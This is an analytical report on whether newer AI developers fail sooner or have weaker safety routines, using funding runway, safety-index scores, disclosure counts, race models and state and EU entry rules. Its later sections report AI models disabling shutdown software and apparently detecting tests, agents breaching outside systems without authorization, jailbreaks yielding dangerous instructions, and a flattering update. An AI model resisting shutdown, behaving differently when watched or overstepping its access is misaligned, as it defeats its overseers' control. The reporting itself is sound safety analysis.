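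Among the four companies that exited before 2026, those that had raised more money exited sooner after founding. DeepMind had raised the least and lasted longest, while Inflection had raised the most and exited soonest. This pattern could be due to chance, since four cases would fall in this order one time in 24. It could also reflect the period, because training became much more expensive between 2014 and 2024. The number of months the money will last is a better measure of a company's endowment than the total raised, because a company with ten times the capital can spend it ten times as fast.

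The endowment argument would be weaker if well-funded developers closed in their first year with most of their money unspent, if exits were as common just after a large funding round as just before the next one was due, or if companies with enough money for three years exited as early as companies with enough for one. xAI has already exited just after a large round.

OpenAI offers a future test of the endowment argument. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine. At that rate, the latest $15 billion would last about four months, and the $122 billion raised in March would last nearly three years. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion in the latest round but cut its target as AI shares fell, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. If its losses stay about the same and investors become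 more reluctant, the argument puts its dangerous period around 2028 or 2029, when OpenAI will be about thirteen years old.

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of that to changes in the value of financing agreements. Excluding those changes, Anthropic lost about $1.1 billion a month, and at that rate the money from its share sale would last about six years. However, Business Today attributes most of the first-half loss to computing costs, which is hard to reconcile with Anews' breakdown.

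That calculation leaves out what Anthropic has promised to spend. Its commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure total about $895 billion, more than eleven times what it raised in the share sale, and about $70 billion of that is due within twelve months. Revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter. A year at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion due, even before salaries. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue over the nine months. A developer with commitments this large could survive for years after its initial capital ran out and still run out of money if a few large customers left.

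## Whether newer AI developers have weaker safety routines (2023–2026)

A developer can run out of money and close or be sold without hurting anybody, so testing whether young developers are less safe takes different evidence from testing whether they fail more often. The ideal measure would be accidents per hour of use, much like the accidents per flight that GAO counted for new and established airlines, but nobody publishes such figures for AI. Most of the evidence is about safety routines, the repeated practices that prevent, detect or limit harm, and it comes largely from what the companies choose to publish.

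### Four things to check

Each of Stinchcombe's four weaknesses suggests something an outsider could check at an AI developer.

| Weakness of new organizations | What to check |
|---|---|
| People have not learned their roles | Whether a particular person or body can stop a release, and whether executives can overrule them |
| Routines are unsettled | Whether the company has written down its tests and incident procedures, and how often it has used them |
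| Colleagues are strangers | How long the safety staff have worked together |
| Few ties to outsiders | Whether outside evaluators and government institutes regularly test its models |

Suppose a tester finds on a Friday that a model due out on Monday will help users attack a hospital's computers. At a company with settled roles, she calls the person who can delay the release, but at a new one she tells her manager, who assumes the security team will deal with it, so nobody delays the release.

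The second check covers whether a procedure has been used as well as whether it is written down, because an untried plan may not work. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after finding that the update made the model too flattering. That withdrawal is better evidence of a working procedure than a promise that the company could withdraw a model if necessary.

Written safety policies are new even at old companies. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the first ones to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists twelve companies that have published one, including Microsoft and Magic, a start-up founded in 2022. In September 2023 Google was 25 years old and Anthropic about two and a half, but neither had an established policy to copy. Stinchcombe thought newness was hardest on organizations with nothing to copy, so some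 of the weakness he described should affect AI companies of any age.

### The 2026 safety index

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sent them a survey. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance.

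Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Founded | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
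| Google DeepMind | September 2010 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | December 2013 (AI laboratory) | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | June 2019 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | September 2009 | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | March 2023 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 0.33 | F | No |

(The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but its text gives a C+. The C fits its grading scale.)

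The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores and the only Fs. If age were unrelated to the scores, the three youngest companies would have the three lowest scores only one time in 84. The letter grades make the gap look slightly larger than it is, since xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points. And Anthropic, which has the highest score, is younger than five of the other eight companies.

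The reviewers found weaknesses in how both old and young companies decide who can stop a release. xAI had not defined who makes release decisions and had no advisory, audit or oversight body. But OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta's policy gave its board no power over releases. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic had given one officer responsibility for its policy.

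Five of the nine companies had published a safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They include one of the three companies founded in 2023 and four of the six older ones. Z.ai had not published a policy, but it reported in the survey that it had rehearsed an emergency within the past year, could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. The institute could not verify the companies' claims, but if Z.ai's are accurate, its incident procedures are better than its lack of a published policy suggests.

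The survey covered the names, aims and sizes of safety teams (Z.ai reported more than ten technical staff), but not how long their members had worked together. A company's age is a poor substitute for this information, because an old company can have a new team. Meta's safety team belongs to a unit the company created in 2025. ByteDance, founded in 2012, had a new safety department by October 2026, according to Wagner and Lindblad (2026). After such a reorganization, an old company may have the problems of a new one for a while, as the Finnish newspapers did.

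Ties to outside evaluators also vary among the older companies. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and METR among its testers, but said outside tests finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, which may weaken their independence. Anthropic came first overall, but one reviewer wrote that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint."

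DeepSeek's weak ties to official testers may have less to do with its age than with its location, because China's counterpart to the British and American institutes did not appear to be set up to test models (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

### Age and score

A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the companies by age matches their order by score. It is 1 if every older company scores higher than every younger one, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if every younger company scores higher. With *n* companies and no ties, it is

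*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a company's rank by age and its rank by score. Alibaba Cloud is the oldest of the nine but sixth by score, so its *d*² is 25. Anthropic is sixth by age and first by score, which gives another 25. The other seven add only 8, so *ρ* is 1 − 348/720, or 0.52. (Treating the three companies from 2023 as the same age gives 0.51.)

Older companies therefore tend to score higher, but the result depends heavily on which companies are in the sample. Leaving out Anthropic raises the correlation to 0.67, but there is no good reason to do so, since a company that doesn't fit the theory is evidence against it.

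The choice of founding date also matters, because several companies have more than one reasonable date. Alibaba Cloud began in 2009 as a computing business. Its parent opened a research academy in 2017 and released its first Qwen language model in April 2023. Google DeepMind took its present form that month, when Google merged DeepMind with another of its laboratories.

| How the companies are dated | Rank correlation |
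|---|---|
| As in the table of scores | 0.52 |
| The same, but Alibaba from its research academy (2017) | 0.67 |
| The same, but Alibaba from its first Qwen model (2023) | 0.73 |
| From the start of the present AI unit | 0.44 |
| From the founding of the corporate owner | 0.30 |

The fourth row uses April 2023 as the starting date for Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and 2025 for Meta. The last row uses the founding years of Google (1998), Alibaba (1999), Meta (2004) and, for xAI, SpaceX (2002).

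None of these choices is entirely right, because a company can be old in some ways and new in others, like the old hospital with a new blood bank. A company's age is a poor measure of how long its safety team has worked together, though it better reflects how long regulators have known the company.

All five correlations are positive, but nine companies are too few to show that the relation is real. If the scores were unrelated to age, a correlation of 0.52 or more would still occur about 8 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with a strong relation, a weak one or none.

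The positive result also comes entirely from the three youngest companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Among the other six, the younger companies tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.60). If safety routines improved with each year of experience, Alibaba Cloud should score well above Anthropic. The scores fit better with a difficult first few years followed by no further benefit from age. The truck companies' safety procedures showed a similar pattern. But something other than age that the three youngest companies share could explain the scores equally well.

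The choice of companies also affects the result. The institute picked those with the most capable models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time. Newer developers such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are missing. Safe Superintelligence presents itself as built around safety, so a high score for it could weaken the correlation considerably.

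Following the same companies over time avoids some of these problems. If companies build better routines as they age, their grades should rise. Eight of the nine were also in the winter 2025 edition, and the Future of Life Institute reports that only Meta's grade improved over the next six months. Grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and stayed the same for the other three.

Half a year is a short time, though, and the grading changed slightly because the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use. xAI also didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less evidence in its favor. The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, which suggests that companies can lose safety commitments as well as gain them as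 they get older.

### How much the scores reflect disclosure

The institute relied mainly on public information, so a company that keeps good routines secret would get a poor grade. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, and answering it was one of the 37 indicators. But answering alone cannot have made much difference, because Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, and their scores are 0.01 apart.

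Openness and good routines may also go together. A company with a written incident plan can easily answer a question about it, while a company without one has a reason to ignore the survey. The scores therefore can't show how many of the companies that didn't respond had good routines.

Older companies tend to score higher on the index, and not only because they disclose more. Age has a rank correlation of 0.52 with scores for "Information sharing," which is mostly about openness. The correlation is nearly as high, at 0.48, for "Current harms," which is closer to conduct because it includes tests of the models' behavior and records of real incidents.

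That area still combines very different problems. xAI got an F there after its Grok chatbot reportedly produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Meta got a D−, partly because of a $375 million jury finding about children's safety. Families have also sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots. These are serious harms at companies of very different ages. Public records can establish that a harm happened, but they don't include how many users each product had, so they can't show whether such harms happen more often at young companies.

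### Country and the Chinese disclosure count

Country could explain much of the age pattern. Five of the nine companies have American owners, counting London-based Google DeepMind. Among those five, the correlation between age and score is only 0.10. The three Chinese companies scored below 0.9, and the only European company came last.

Chinese companies might score poorly because their regulators require different things. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. However, reviewers for the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that requirements to label content and report incidents gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

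A count of Chinese model releases, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in October 2026, avoids the problem by comparing companies within one country. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It counted only specific findings about a named model, such as how often the model refused harmful requests, and excluded general statements that a company had tested its model.

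| Developers | Releases | With a published safety result | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) | 317 | 20 | 6.3 |
| Four technology giants (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) | 540 | 11 | 2.0 |
| All | 857 | 31 | 3.6 |

The start-ups published safety results for about three times as large a share of their models as the giants did, the opposite of what the index suggests about age. But both groups did badly. Only nine of the 857 models had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A safety result published three months after launch may help researchers, but it cannot help customers decide whether to use the model at launch.

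Chance would produce a gap this large between start-ups and giants only about once in a thousand times if each release were independent, but releases from the same company are not. A company that decides to publish results will probably do so for several models in a row, so one careful start-up could account for many of the 20.

How companies name and number their models also affects the percentages. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply the result for a main model to its other sizes. If two companies each publish a thorough test of their main model, but one sells it in two sizes and the other in ten, the first gets 50 percent and the second 10 percent for the same work. The giants released an average of 135 models each and the start-ups 63, so this could explain some of the gap. SemiAnalysis warned against using the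 percentages to rank companies by safety.

Timing may explain more of the difference. The giants' totals include models from 2021 and 2022, when companies had less reason to publish safety results, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun all began in 2023 and have no models from those years. A fairer comparison would use only models of similar capability released in the same year, and count each model family once.

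Chinese companies also run tests that they don't publish. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, describes a large set of tests that companies must run and whose results they must submit to regulators. Most of this testing covers political and social content, not whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025, but it didn't name the model in most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

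### Tests of the models themselves

Outside tests of models do not depend on what developers disclose. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests in which Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, tried to get around models' safeguards. Among models from Chinese start-ups, MiniMax's resisted 100 percent of attempts, DeepSeek's 87 percent and Moonshot's 42 percent. Two models from Alibaba resisted 84 and 32 percent.

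Those two Alibaba models are 52 points apart, so knowing the company's age would help little in choosing between them. One vendor's tests of a handful of models can't rule out an average difference between young and old companies, but any such difference is probably small compared with the variation between models.

Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes a cruder test, in which researchers used a simple, well-known trick to get instructions for making dangerous drugs and weapons. It worked on models from both a young company, DeepSeek, and an old one, Alibaba.

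DeepSeek's models may be getting safer as the company ages. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that a DeepSeek model released in October 2026 behaved better than earlier versions in several of 34 tests run by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group. When warned of a shutdown, the model still disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

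Fangcun received no funding or special access from DeepSeek, so its findings are more useful than a company's own account. But the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. The improvement could also come from better training methods across the industry. Researchers could attribute it to DeepSeek's growing experience only if they showed that its models improved faster than those of older companies over the same period.

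### Open weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work. If a developer publishes them, anybody can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take it back, so a procedure for withdrawing a model within 12 hours does little good once thousands of people have copied it. DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models, so their low scores may partly reflect how they release models rather than how old the companies are.

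Publishing model weights does not explain xAI's F, because xAI does not publish the weights of its newest models. It also does not explain why DeepSeek scored about 0.4 points lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, which publish weights too.

A young company that publishes its model's weights also needs more testing before release than a company that can withdraw a model afterwards, so open weights are a poor excuse for having few routines. OpenAI reported that it had retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous it could become in biology and hacking. It did not do the same for GPT-5.5, because outsiders could not get that model's weights.

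### What founders bring with them

Anthropic is the clearest exception to the age pattern. It was about five years old when the institute gathered its evidence, half the age of OpenAI, and it led in five of the six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. This may be because Anthropic's founders cared more about safety than other founders did. In the survey, Anthropic said it began as a safety research laboratory. At the other extreme, the reviewers criticized Mistral's leaders for consistently playing down the risks of advanced AI.

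Another explanation is that Anthropic's founders already had some of what a new organization lacks. Many of them had worked together at OpenAI, and several had done safety research or policy work there. On Stinchcombe's account, this should have spared them much of the early confusion about who does what.

But experience at an established developer is not enough to give a new company strong safety routines. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI's first team included people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, yet Mistral and xAI have two of the three lowest scores. Founders probably bring routines from their old jobs, so a researcher who spent five years making models more capable may know a lot about training and very little about incident response. The Munich founders' industry experience helped their businesses survive, but survival depends on different skills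 than safety does.

Anthropic published its written policy in September 2023, before OpenAI published its first in December, so it cannot have copied OpenAI's. Its founders could still have brought informal habits with them, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Telling whether they brought habits or only good intentions would require evidence from the company's first year. A settled set of tests for its first model would point to habits, while tests that were improvised at first and improved later would point to good intentions alone.

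The two explanations lead to different advice. If routines matter more, a new developer can hire an experienced safety team or copy a published policy. If priorities matter more, the company may ignore the copied policy as it rushes to catch up with its competitors. Nine companies are far too few to separate these effects, because each has a different combination of founders, country and way of releasing models.

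### Unauthorized access in 2026

In 2026, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside computer systems without authorization. In September, for example, Australia said that an OpenAI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, had breached a government health portal. The safety index's reviewers also considered a case at Alibaba in which a model acted without permission, and thought the company had handled it properly.

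None of these companies is among the three founded in 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also have the four highest scores in the index. The number of known incidents also depends on how much a company tests and uses its agents, what its models can do, and whether it discloses incidents. This pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that older companies with better safety scores are more dangerous.

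An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose an established developer runs its agents 100,000 times a month and a start-up runs its agents 5,000 times. One run in 10,000 leads to unauthorized access at each company, so their agents are equally safe. The established developer discloses 80 percent of its incidents, and the start-up discloses 20 percent.

| | Runs a month | Incidents | Disclosed incidents |
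|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Start-up, equally safe | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Start-up, five times as dangerous | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If both developers' agents were equally safe, the established developer would have 80 times as many disclosed incidents as the start-up. Even if the start-up's agents were five times as dangerous, the established developer would still have 16 times as many. Similarly, most of the new airlines of the early 1990s had no accidents only because they flew so little.

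Differences in capability also make the comparison harder. A model that is bad at hacking may fail to break into a health portal even if its developer's safety routines are poor. CAISI, the US government institute that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was less capable at cyber tasks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai had not published its own results on those tests. A young developer with a weaker model could therefore go several years without a serious incident, then have its first when its models catch up.

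The incidents are strong evidence that a published policy and a large safety team do not guarantee control over a model. They are also a reason not to treat the index as a ranking of how safely models behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives a similar warning and recommends using the scores to judge how companies govern themselves.

To find out whether a young developer would have done worse with the same models, researchers would need to know how many times each company's agents ran with access to outside systems, count incidents by the same definition at every company, and compare models of roughly equal ability. It would also help to know how long each company took to notice its incidents. A company that stops an agent within four minutes has better safety routines than one that learns about the breach from the victim three weeks later, even if both have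 had the same number of incidents.

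## Rules that ease or restrict entry to frontier AI (2023–2026)

If new AI developers have weaker safety routines, a government could keep them out, supervise them closely from the start, or wait to regulate them until they are larger. By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws on the most capable AI models. None requires a new developer to get a licence before training a model, and several exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties.

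The dispute over these rules is mainly about safety, and the arguments rely on theoretical models and comparisons with other industries because nobody has measured how changing the rules affects the number of AI incidents. The rules also affect which start-ups survive, but driving a start-up into bankruptcy does not necessarily improve safety.

### How more competitors could make everybody less careful

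A newcomer may be careless, as many new trucking companies were about drivers' hours. It may also push older rivals to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how this pressure could arise.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

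Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

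*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. As the number of teams grows, each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

The effect of extra teams also depends on what they know about one another. The table applies the model's formulas with *e* = 0.5.

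| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1: chance of disaster (%) | Five teams, *μ* = 1 (%) | Two teams, *μ* = 6 (%) | Five teams, *μ* = 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own | 56 | 72 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Everybody's | 42 | 67 | 8.1 | 18.7 |

When *μ* is 1, skipping every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in skill, and five teams are much more dangerous than two. When *μ* is 6, skill matters far more. If each team then knows only its own skill, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

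In 2013 the researchers thought real developers were close to the top row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test one another's released models, which puts them closer to the bottom row. In that row, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. A newcomer far behind the top two therefore does not affect the winner's safety, but an old technology company that catches up with the leader can make the race much more dangerous.

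Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually reduce the risk. Their model leaves out newness. In it, a team can be completely safe on its first day by choosing to be, whereas a real start-up might want good incident procedures but not know how to run them. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and it includes no regulators, lawsuits or customers that might punish a careless team.

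*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster is equally bad for every team. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk instead falls on the developer that skips precautions. That developer moves faster and avoids the cost of safety, but it can lose its own gains, so it has a reason to be careful.

The risk of a shared disaster may deter developers less than one would expect. Suppose a developer is sure that its rival will release a dangerous model in June, and that this release could ruin them both. Waiting until August would give up the lead without protecting the developer. This would be true even if the possible disaster were ten times worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model in which players deploy early however large the catastrophe is.

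*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that racing means giving up some safety but disputes that racing benefits the racer. It argues that the prize may be smaller than it looks and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If developers believed this, adding a competitor would not necessarily start a race.

Four established developers have weakened earlier pledges to pause, which is some evidence of competitive pressure. But their closest rivals were mostly one another, so keeping start-ups out might not have changed much.

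### The case for letting new developers in

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build the strongest models. The race model doesn't account for this concern, because disaster is the only outcome in it that is bad for everyone. In the model, a single team with no rivals would choose complete safety, and the result would count as perfect even if the team then used its AI to take over every other industry.

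Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in lawyers and staff time and takes a year to obtain. A start-up with $200 million that spends $10 million a month on everything else would have $60 million left when it got the licence, enough for six months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so it took in $20 million in under three hours. An established company could also keep selling its existing models while it waited.

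Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended an AI licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. OpenAI would have been better placed than most companies to get a licence. That advantage doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a good reason to want support from people who don't run AI companies.

Open entry also lets people leave a developer they consider careless and start a more careful one. If entry had been closed, Anthropic's founders could only have argued with their managers at OpenAI or quit the field. However, the founders of Mistral and xAI also came from established developers, and their companies have much lower safety grades than Anthropic, so open entry lets in less careful founders too.

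In the race model, a team that puts more effort into safety than its rivals is likely to lose unless it is also more capable. A careful newcomer makes the rest of the industry safer only if others copy its methods, customers come to expect them, or it takes business from a more dangerous company.

New companies may also try different approaches to safety. If the leading developers all train and test models in much the same way, they may all miss the same fault. But trying a new testing method doesn't necessarily require a new frontier developer, since a university or an outside evaluator might be able to do it if an existing developer gives them access to its models. The argument for entry is stronger when the new idea concerns how to train the model.

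### An invented example of ten new developers

Whether these benefits justify open entry depends partly on how many extra incidents newcomers cause. Nobody knows that number, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose five established developers each average 0.1 serious incidents a year, or one every ten years. One new developer enters at the start of each year for ten years. Each newcomer averages 0.3 serious incidents a year for its first three years and 0.1 a year afterwards.

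The established developers operate for 50 company-years and cause 5 expected incidents. The newcomers operate for 55 company-years, of which 27 fall within a company's first three years. They therefore add

27 × 0.3 + 28 × 0.1 = 10.9 incidents.

If newcomers were as safe as the established developers, they would still add 5.5 incidents because there would be more developers. The other 5.4 come from newness. If good early supervision halved the starting rate to 0.15, the newcomers would add 6.85 incidents, only 1.35 of them from newness.

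The result is different if each newcomer replaces the oldest developer, so that there are always five.

| | Total incidents in ten years, starting rate 0.3 | Total incidents, starting rate 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Each newcomer replaces the oldest developer | 10.4 | 6.35 |
| Newcomers add to the existing five | 15.9 | 11.85 |

If new developers replace existing ones, the 5.5 incidents from having more developers disappear, but the 5.4 from newness remain. With the lower starting rate, ten years of replacement cause only 1.35 more incidents than no entry.

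Real newcomers could fall anywhere between these cases. If incidents depend mainly on how much people use AI, a newcomer that takes customers from an older company is close to replacing it, even if both stay in business. If the main danger is an accident during training or theft of the model, every additional developer adds its own risk.

The same arithmetic can be used to test whether careful founders would make the industry safer. If every newcomer had only 0.05 incidents a year from its first day, ten of them alongside the existing five companies would still add 2.75 incidents. The established developers would have to cut their own rate by 55 percent to offset that. If the newcomers replaced older companies instead, the total would fall from 5 to 3.

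The example keeps the established developers' incident rate fixed, so it leaves out the effect of racing. If competition raised that rate from 0.1 to 0.15, the original five would cause another 2.5 incidents. The example also counts every incident equally, although one disaster could matter more than all the other incidents combined.

### How the laws treat a rich newcomer

Larch is an invented developer with 80 employees and no revenue. It has raised $3 billion, spent $1.2 billion on computing for research in the past year, and started training a very large model.

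California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much computing costs about $140 million, which Larch can easily afford.

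Most of the law's main duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies under common control. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Larch has none of these duties. An investor's revenue counts toward the threshold only if that investor controls Larch.

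Larch would still have to publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. But the civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so Larch would not face them if it failed to report an incident.

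In 2025, a California State Assembly committee analysis proposed a $100 million revenue threshold, alongside the computing threshold, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review this choice each year and recommend whether to change the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" companies. Larch is well resourced in any ordinary sense, so the department could reasonably recommend a test based on spending or capital.

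The RAISE Act, as the New York State Legislature first passed it in 2025, covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It would have covered Larch once Larch had trained its first model.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the change as bringing the act closer to California's law. The change spares companies from following two different definitions, but it also exempts Larch from the main duties.

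The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, but only large ones must register, name their main owners and help pay for the office that administers the act. The office can also add reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. This power isn't expressly limited to large developers, so New York might be able to use it to get more information from a company like Larch.

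Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audits only above the same $500 million threshold, so Larch is exempt too.

A large developer must hire an auditor from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Suppose a company opens in January 2028 and first passes $500 million in revenue during 2030. It would qualify as large on January 1, 2031, and would have to hire an auditor by about April 1, which is more than three years after it opened and, in the invented example, after its most dangerous years.

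The European Union's AI Act treats Larch differently. The Act has no minimum revenue, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If Larch offers its model in the EU, it must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company without revenue can still be fined up to €15 million.

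The act calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. The EU usually defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. With 80 employees and no turnover, Larch could qualify despite its billions, unless its links to investors disqualified it. It could also avoid most of the act's duties as long as it used the model only for internal work.

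| Law | Do the main safety duties apply to Larch? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Revenue |
| New York, as first passed | Yes, once it has trained the model | Spending on computing |
| New York, as amended | No | Revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Revenue |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Computing used in training |

### Why exempt a company without revenue?

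California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Such a company may have five people who understand model safety, and paperwork takes time they could spend testing the model. The research on airlines also suggests that losing money can make a company less safe, so an expensive rule could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

Revenue is also a rough measure of how many people a model can affect, although a developer that publishes its model's weights for free could have millions of users and earn nothing. A developer with no customers could still train a model that escapes its control or is stolen. The exemption therefore makes more sense for harms that grow with sales, such as misleading patients about their medicines, than for the catastrophic risks these laws mainly address.

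The cost also depends on the duty. Start-ups such as Magic have published safety policies, so a young company can write one. An annual audit probably costs more. A government could require every frontier developer to have a safety policy and report incidents, with penalties for noncompliance, and require annual audits only of companies above a certain level of revenue or capital.

California acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation. But a start-up can be founded and build a dangerous model in less time than a legislature takes to pass a law.

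### Licences, triggers, probation and shared testing

A government that wants new developers to be safer has several tools, which address different weaknesses that Stinchcombe attributed to new organizations.

| Option | Weaknesses it could reduce | Weaknesses it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | Unclear roles, few ties to regulators | Untried routines, staff who are strangers |
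| Computing or spending trigger | None directly, but it can make duties apply earlier | Depends on the duties |
| Probation with an early audit | Unclear roles, poor routines | Staff who are strangers |
| Shared testing service | Missing test routines, few ties to outside evaluators | Unclear roles, staff who are strangers |

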